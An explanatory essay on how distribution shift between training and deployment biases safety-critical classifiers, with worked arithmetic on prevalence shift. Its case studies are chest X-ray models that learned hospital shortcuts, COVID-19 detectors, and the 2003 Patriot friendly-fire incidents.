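# Distribution shift between training and deployment as a source of systematic bias in safety-critical classifiers

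## Why errors lean one way when the setting changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as X-rays, radar tracks, molecules or chatbot messages, into classes. Often there are two classes, true cases that call for some action and harmless ones. Developers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. Instead, they collect examples whose classes they already know, called the training data, and run a learning procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match those classes as closely as possible. The finished classifier usually gives each new input a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as a probability. It raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, called the threshold.

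The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary operations.

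A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment or cause substantial economic loss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses this definition for machines that act with little human supervision. A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is safety-critical, unlike a program that recommends films.

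Classifiers are trained on the assumption that the cases they will be used on come from the same population as the training examples. Often they don't, for example because the hospital, season, or camera is different. Distribution shift is any such difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random error comes from chance differences between samples. One sample of patients may contain a few too many smokers and the next a few too few, so estimates scatter on both sides of the truth. The typical size of this error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples. Systematic bias is error that leans the same way across many cases. It comes from the method of collecting data, so collecting more data the same way does not remove it.

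Surveys can show the difference clearly because their results can sometimes be checked against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the US government's count of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The largest survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would typically be off by about a tenth of a percentage point, but by May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of home addresses, was off by about 4 points at that time, and its stated margin of error had included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

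Their explanation is an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the spread of the answers in the population. The term that matters most is ρ, the correlation between whether a person's answer entered the data and what that answer was. In a random sample, ρ is practically zero. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 answers, a ρ of about 0.011 produces a 17-point error. Almost any inspection of the data would miss a correlation that small, and collecting another 250,000 answers from the same source would not remove it. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

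The Facebook sample had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. The shortfall was nearly 20 percentage points. Anyone who knew about both the shortfall and the lower vaccination rate could have predicted that the sample would overestimate vaccination, though not the full size of the error.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in polling for the 2024 US presidential election. It measured each state's error in standard errors, the typical size of a random miss. Errors in the estimates of Donald Trump's vote were within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The misses in those states need not have been larger in percentage points, because a larger sample reduces the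 standard error without correcting the bias.

The same logic applies to a classifier, although it estimates a whole rule and a survey estimates one number. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, warn that a mismatch between the people studied and the people a medical test will serve can cause systematic errors that larger datasets cannot fix. The usual check will not reveal these errors, because developers test on a random part of their data that they held back, and that part has the same slant as the rest. Even another team's dataset may share the slant, because some patients, such as the severely ill, can be hard for any team to recruit. More data helps when it comes from the places and people that the first collection missed.

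### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk should have the disease. External validation tests a finished model on data from a setting not used to build it. Abstention means the classifier gives no answer on a case and passes it on, usually to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers.

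The AUROC, the figure that developers quote most, depends only on the order of the scores. A bias that pushes all scores the same way can therefore be severe without changing the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for cancer surgery.

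### Three ways a setting can change

If x is the input and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) how common each label is, and p(y|x) how probable each label is for a given input. Each kind of shift changes one of these distributions while something else stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not p(y|x), so the same input should still get the same label. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians.

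This kind of shift does no harm if the classifier has learned the correct relation between input and label for all inputs. It causes errors when the learned rule fits only the region where training examples were plentiful. Dockès and colleagues tested this by predicting who smokes among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 90,000 people for training and 9,000 for testing. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on older people did. A flexible model outperformed a linear one with or without the age difference, contrary to the common intuition that simple models perform better when the population changes.

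The direction of the error depends on what the learned rule does with inputs unlike its training data. Sometimes common sense is enough to predict the direction. Darkness removes the contrast a camera system uses to detect people, so the system is more likely to miss pedestrians than to detect ones who aren't there. With an unfamiliar brand of scanner, there may be no such reason to expect one kind of error over the other.

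**Prevalence shift**, also called label shift or prior probability shift, changes p(y) but not p(x|y). True cases become rarer or more common but look the same as before. For example, a far larger share of coughing patients have influenza in January than in July, with much the same symptoms. Developers also create this shift themselves when, because true cases are often scarce, they build training sets with a much higher share of true cases than would occur in any clinic.

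The direction of error is easiest to predict when the shift is in how common true cases are. If they are rarer in deployment than in training, the predicted probabilities are too high and a larger share of alarms are false. If they are more common, the probabilities are too low, and a threshold that was sensible before misses too many cases.

**Concept shift** changes p(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States. In parts of the South a "coke" can be any soft drink, while elsewhere it is a cola, so a program that interprets orders would need a different rule in each place. Concept shift can go unnoticed until someone checks the labels, because the inputs alone may not show that anything has changed.

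Anyone who knows what changed can infer the direction of concept shift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, using records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predictions rose because patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Yet fewer died, so a patient with a given record faced a lower risk than before. Anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, so a model built on older outcomes was bound to overestimate the risk. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

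### Shortcuts

A shift does the most damage to a classifier that has learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats the standard example of a network that recognises cows by the grass under them. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so the rule scores well on any test drawn from the same collection of photographs, but the network misses a cow on a beach. Networks also make the opposite error, and have labelled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep.

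A classifier that relies on a shortcut misses cases where the cue is absent and raises false alarms where the cue appears without the condition it is meant to detect. Someone who knows the cue can predict which error will be more common in a new setting. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. In a clinic, where the healthy men are also older, such a test would tend to classify them as sick.

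Usually nobody knows the cue in advance, and finding it takes a deliberate comparison. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a hip-fracture model that had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out X-rays from its training collection. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the order and other details of hospital routine, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from how the hospital handled the patient.

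Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because a cue that appears with the label in a thousand pictures will generally appear with it in a million from the same source.

### What rarity does to alarms

Simple multiplication shows the effect of prevalence shift on a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, run on 10,000 cases at three different prevalences.

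| | 10% true cases | 1% true cases | 0.1% true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless cases | 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 450 | 495 | about 500 |
| All alarms | 1,350 | 585 | about 509 |
| Alarms that are right | 67% | 15% | 1.8% |

The classifier is the same in every column. It catches nine in ten true cases and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless ones. At 10% prevalence, two in three alarms are correct, but at 0.1% a doctor or operator would have to work through more than fifty alarms to find one real case, and people tend to stop responding when so many alarms are false.

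A recent competition produced the same collapse with real images. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on eleven teams that built detectors for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed and doctors check it regularly with a camera. The best entry had an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the cancers, 32% of its alarms were correct on the full test set, where about 12% of images showed cancer or its precursors. The organisers then resampled the images to one such image per hundred normal ones, closer to the rate in a clinic, and the share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%. The table's fixed-rate arithmetic predicts about 3.3%, so rarity alone accounts for practically the whole drop. This match is expected, because resampling changes the prevalence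 but not the images themselves.

### Correcting a probability

If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, a simple correction exists and needs no retraining. It is easiest in odds, the probability of a true case divided by the probability of a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a particular input are the prior odds (those implied by the prevalence alone) multiplied by a factor for how much more typical that input is of true cases than of harmless ones. Under prevalence shift this factor stays the same. One can therefore take out the old prior odds and put in the new ones:

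new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose a classifier trained at 10% prevalence gives a patient a score of 50%, but the clinic now using it has a prevalence of 1%. A score of 50% means odds of 1:1. The prior odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so the corrected odds are 1:11, or a probability of about 8%.

The odds implied by every score need the same correction factor of 1/11, so every uncorrected score is too high, which is how this shift produces a systematic bias. A case scored at an old threshold of 10% now has a real probability of 1%, so a user who meant to tolerate nine false alarms for each true case at that point is tolerating 99.

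Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effects of these shifts on 30 medical image tasks by varying the ratio of the most common class to the rarest from 1:1 to 10:1. Calibration worsened as prevalence moved further from that in the development data, and thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over. A widely used correction that only makes scores more or less extreme did not solve the problem. A version that also shifted all scores in one direction, based on the new prevalence, kept calibration error close to zero. Decisions based on recalibrated scores had 25% fewer mistakes on average. Of 53 published studies that used the same datasets, one mentioned recalibration.

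The correction assumes that true cases and harmless cases each look the same in the new setting as in the old, and that the original scores were well calibrated. It also requires at least a rough estimate of the new prevalence, though Godau and colleagues found that their method tolerated moderate errors in that estimate.

The share of cases that set off the alarm gives an estimate of prevalence without any new labels. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an alarm rate of 5.85% implies a prevalence of (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. When true cases are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can badly distort this estimate. If specificity at the new site is really 94%, the same calculation with that figure gives a negative prevalence, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

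Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, offer a less demanding method that adjusts all predictions until their average equals the known share of each class, whatever kind of shift has occurred. They prove that if this share is exactly right and the average was off to begin with, the adjustment reduces the chosen measure of error on the new data. It corrects only the average, so predictions for individual patients can still get worse.

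### When the direction cannot be foreseen

Real settings usually change in several ways at once, and the changes can have opposite effects on errors. Moving a test from a specialist clinic to a general practice lowers the prevalence, so a larger share of alarms are false, as the arithmetic above shows. The move also changes the kind of patients tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed on people already suspected of a disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it for screening. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both rates as stable for practical purposes, which is reasonable for a first estimate but can mislead them about which kind of error to worry about. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75% in the general practice and specificity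 rose from 95% to 98%, then at 1% prevalence 27% of alarms would be right, compared with 15% in the table, but the test would miss a quarter of the true cases instead of a tenth.

The data may not be enough to determine which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell prevalence shift from covariate shift from data alone. The two call for different responses. Suppose a new hospital starts using a classifier and high scores become much less frequent. If the disease is rarer there but looks the same, a score of 50% now overstates the risk and needs correcting. If instead the patients are younger, and age was among the inputs, a score of 50% may still mean a 50% risk. Correcting the scores to remove a supposed bias towards false alarms would then make every estimate too low and create a bias towards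 missed cases.

Knowing what causes what can sometimes settle which kind of shift to assume. Diseases cause symptoms, so for a classifier that uses symptoms or images, *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends prevalence shift as the natural assumption. Where the inputs cause the outcome, as age and a recent heart attack raise the risk of dying in surgery, covariate shift is the better starting point. Neither assumption covers a new scanner that alters the images, or a shortcut that nobody has found. In those cases the direction of the error is unknown until someone collects labelled cases in the new setting and counts the errors.

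## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on signs of the hospital

In 2017, researchers reported that a network called CheXNet could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays about as well as radiologists. Its training and test images all came from one hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the network and tested it at other hospitals. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this kind of classifier at outside hospitals before.

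"Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" (Zech et al., 2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labeled Mount Sinai's images from radiology reports also marked pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

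The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients who were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
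| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did clearly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but there were only 39 images with pneumonia there, too few to tell a real drop from chance.

The network in the bottom row, trained on both hospitals, reached 0.931 on the mixed test, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The mixed test includes many pairs in which the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it comes from NIH. A network can get those pairs right by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score, whatever the lungs look like. This doesn't help when both patients come from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone would score 0.861 on the mixed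 test.

The network trained on pooled hospital data scored 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three scores there, but 0.931 would have been too high an estimate of its performance at that site.

### How the network could tell the hospitals apart

To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

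Within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a classifier built for one hospital could have learned to use the department as a shortcut.

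### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

NIH and Mount Sinai differed in their patients, machines and labels, as well as in how common pneumonia was. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients (1,000) had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each set, then tested it on held-out patients from the same set and on the Indiana images.

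The second column below is simple arithmetic: the AUROC of a rule that looks at nothing but the hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, inside | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

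In the top row, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients are from Mount Sinai, while 9,990 of the 19,000 others are from NIH. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, there is about a 52% chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the hospital rule ranks them correctly. In nearly all the remaining pairs, both patients are from the same hospital, so the rule is no better than chance and ranks half of them correctly. That adds up to 0.76, higher than the network's 0.739 in the balanced set, where the hospital didn't help and the network had to use signs of pneumonia in the image.

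The inside score rises with the imbalance because the hospital becomes a better clue and the test patients come from the same unbalanced set. The clue is useless in Indiana, where every patient comes from the same hospital group. The outside scores fell as the imbalance grew, perhaps because some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's than others, for reasons unrelated to pneumonia. With 39 cases that fall is uncertain, and the ranges for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. There is much stronger evidence for the gap between inside and outside scores, which was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

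### Which patients the shortcut harms

A network that has learned to associate Mount Sinai with pneumonia gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than an NIH patient with the same signs of disease. With one threshold for both hospitals, it will tend to miss pneumonia at NIH and raise false alarms at Mount Sinai. At a third hospital, the type of error depends on which training hospital its images resemble. The network will flag more healthy patients if the images carry traces of portable machines, and miss more sick patients if they look like NIH's.

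Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening service might want, instead of measuring misses at a fixed threshold. Worse performance therefore appeared as more false alarms. The network trained on data from both hospitals flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the mixed test and 77% in the Indiana test.

They also warned about a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, and many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show one. A classifier that had learned to detect the drain would miss untreated patients, who most need to be identified. It could still do well in tests at other hospitals, because drains are associated with pneumothorax there too.

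### COVID-19 classifiers

The pandemic produced an extreme version of the same problem. Developers needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly, and many took them from one collection and their negative examples from another, so every difference between the two collections perfectly separated sick from healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee called this worst-case confounding and examined its effect on classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

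They trained networks in the same way as the published systems. The positives were 408 X-rays from an online collection, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negatives came from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer telltale differences between them. Networks trained on either dataset had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance.

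Network size did not explain the gap, because simpler models had one just as large. Concept shift was also an unlikely cause, because the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The team first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the shoulders. The team then trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the X-rays did contain real signs of disease that a classifier could learn, but it also altered the markers and borders.

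Neither method proves that a classifier depends on a particular cue, so the researchers edited images by hand. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The classifier's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The predicted odds for the positive patient fell sharply, but the probability stayed above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, increased the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold.

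The models were therefore likely to raise false alarms at a hospital whose markers resembled those in the positive collection, and to miss infections at one with NIH-style markers. Probably few patients were exposed to either error. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

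### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray, and can use them as shortcuts if disease rates differ between groups in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. They measured unfairness mainly by the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model wrongly cleared.

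At the hospital that supplied the training data, models trained in the standard way had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose internal features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. Methods that discourage models from using group information as a shortcut worked well at that hospital. In detecting an enlarged heart, standard models had a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40, and some of the corrected models closed it with little change in AUROC. The fairer models sometimes had larger calibration gaps between groups.

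Models with better overall AUROCs in Boston also tended to have better ones elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites, and in three more the link was positive but weak. Fairness carried over almost perfectly for the combination of fluid around the lungs and age.

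One model was trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with nothing wrong. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness check at Stanford could not have detected this gap, because it came from the shift to Boston, which affected women more.

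The most effective method was to choose, from the models with acceptable accuracy, those whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's demographic group. On average, this led to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the model that was fairest at the training site. Yang and colleagues caution against removing all such information, since sex, for instance, is a real cause of differences in some diseases.

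### Newer pretrained models

Many developers now fit a small classifier to the output of a large pretrained model instead of training a separate network for each disease. The pretrained model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. If embeddings contained only medical information, the classifier could not use signs of the hospital as a shortcut.

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) examined 18 public models using X-rays from many US sites. A simple classifier using the models' embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for guessing the most common institution. Zech and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy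 in 2018, but they had an easier task, with only three hospital systems to tell apart, and trained a whole network to do it.

The X-ray collections that researchers share also contain traces of their source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a network to sort images from four widely used collections by source, and found strong signatures that the network learned easily. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) gave networks the same task on the same four collections to see whether models were taking shortcuts.

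*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may contain site information without using it for diagnosis. One direct check is to compare a classifier's performance on images with and without chest drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), classifiers built on the pretrained model MedCLIP detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without. This small difference does not rule out reliance on drains. If a classifier added the same amount to the score of every image with a drain, neither AUROC would change, but untreated patients with pneumothorax could still fall below the threshold.

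Scores have fallen less at new hospitals in several recent studies than in the early ones. A Thai system described in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) had a mean AUROC of 0.994 at the institution that developed it and 0.970 across 13 other hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two networks trained on NIH images. One had the same design as the network Zech and colleagues had used, and its average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 when it was moved to Stanford.

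Its thresholds did much worse. Sensitivity fell from 42% to less than 1% for edema (fluid in the lungs) and from 41% to 14% for an enlarged heart, although the AUROC for both stayed above 0.82. The other network caught no edema, but its sensitivity for partly collapsed lung tissue rose from 50% to 70%. The direction of the error therefore depended on the finding, the network and the hospital. The Thai system's sensitivity also shifted at its fixed threshold, though some conditions had too few cases for a precise estimate.

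Signs of the hospital remain, but the loss of accuracy in ranking patients appears to have shrunk, at least on these tasks. The bias at a fixed threshold can still be very large.

### What the remedies achieved

As Zech and colleagues expected, balancing disease rates between the training hospitals made a network's score at those hospitals a reliable predictor of its score at an outside hospital. It did not clearly produce a better classifier. The balanced network scored 0.732 in Indiana, while the one trained on all the unbalanced data from both hospitals scored 0.815. The second network had far more images to learn from, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but balancing meant discarding data that could have helped the classifier. Balancing hospitals also leaves differences between departments in place, and it is impossible when every positive case comes from one source.

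Developers can also try to remove the cue during training. They train a second network to predict the cue from the classifier's internal features, and they penalise the classifier when the prediction is correct. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used this method to stop a classifier from using whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and the classifier's results at an outside hospital improved. The method requires developers to know the cue beforehand. DeGrave and colleagues note that it also fails under worst-case confounding, where removing all information about the source would also remove the information needed for diagnosis.

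Penalising signs of the source too heavily does harm even in milder cases. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained on NIH images and tested on Stanford images. As they increased the penalty, the AUROC at Stanford first rose, then fell. When they removed signs of the source from embeddings of another collection, the method that removed the most also reduced accuracy the most. They took their source labels from the way the files were organised, so the labels may not correspond to actual hospitals. The trade-off is still plausible, because the use of a portable scanner indicates both which ward the patient was in and that the patient was very sick.

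Collecting better data avoids some of these compromises. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The images differed in both ways in the dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but in neither way in the three that medical professionals had curated. However, a dataset can pass that check and still contain telltale markers. The Spanish data that DeGrave and colleagues had expected to be cleaner also produced a large gap.

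Testing at outside hospitals exposed most of the failures described here. As of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such testing for clinical AI, according to Yang and colleagues. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity in outside tests, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%, so false alarms were the more common problem. A classifier can also do well at an outside hospital by relying on a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the presence of a chest drain. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals, so shortcuts may have contributed to the AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.76 too. Testing on edited images, such as X-rays with swapped markers, can reveal some of these shortcuts.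 An outside test that reports only the AUROC would also have missed the collapse in edema detection at Stanford. To find an error like that, a hospital has to run the classifier at its intended threshold on its own labelled X-rays, with enough true cases of each condition to count the misses.

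## Patriot air defence and the friendly aircraft of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for missiles that can destroy aircraft or other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets after their screens showed incoming missiles. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, they hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

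Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, but their assumptions about the threats and the kind of war it would face played the role that training data plays for a learned classifier. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so false alarms were the error to expect.

### From a radar track to a launch

The radar detects an object and measures its position repeatedly to produce a track. The computer then compares the track's flight behaviour with written criteria for each kind of threat. The two kinds that mattered in 2003 were tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that climbs and then falls steeply onto its target, while an anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal and so heads straight for the battery.

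The battery also sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Patriot treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each Patriot launch, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

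The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them, queried it, got no reply and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria, like a low threshold, catch more kinds of missile but also more aircraft that fly like one.

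There are conflicting accounts of how the F/A-18 was shot down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also identified the jet as a missile, and everyone involved grew more confident that it was one. The second report was weak confirmation, because both batteries used the same kind of equipment and could make the same error.

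Hawley instead attributes the track to radar interference. On his account there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and detected the jet.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, offers some support for this. Before the invasion, he watched false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait. Soldiers told him they had never seen anything like them, and the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. If interference between radars caused the false tracks, the setting had changed the inputs as well as the mix of missiles and aircraft.

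### A design for heavy missile attack

Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a US missile shield of the 1970s. Hawley considers that logic reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there was more air traffic and confusion was more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left people too little time to handle each step of an engagement. The mode's apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it.

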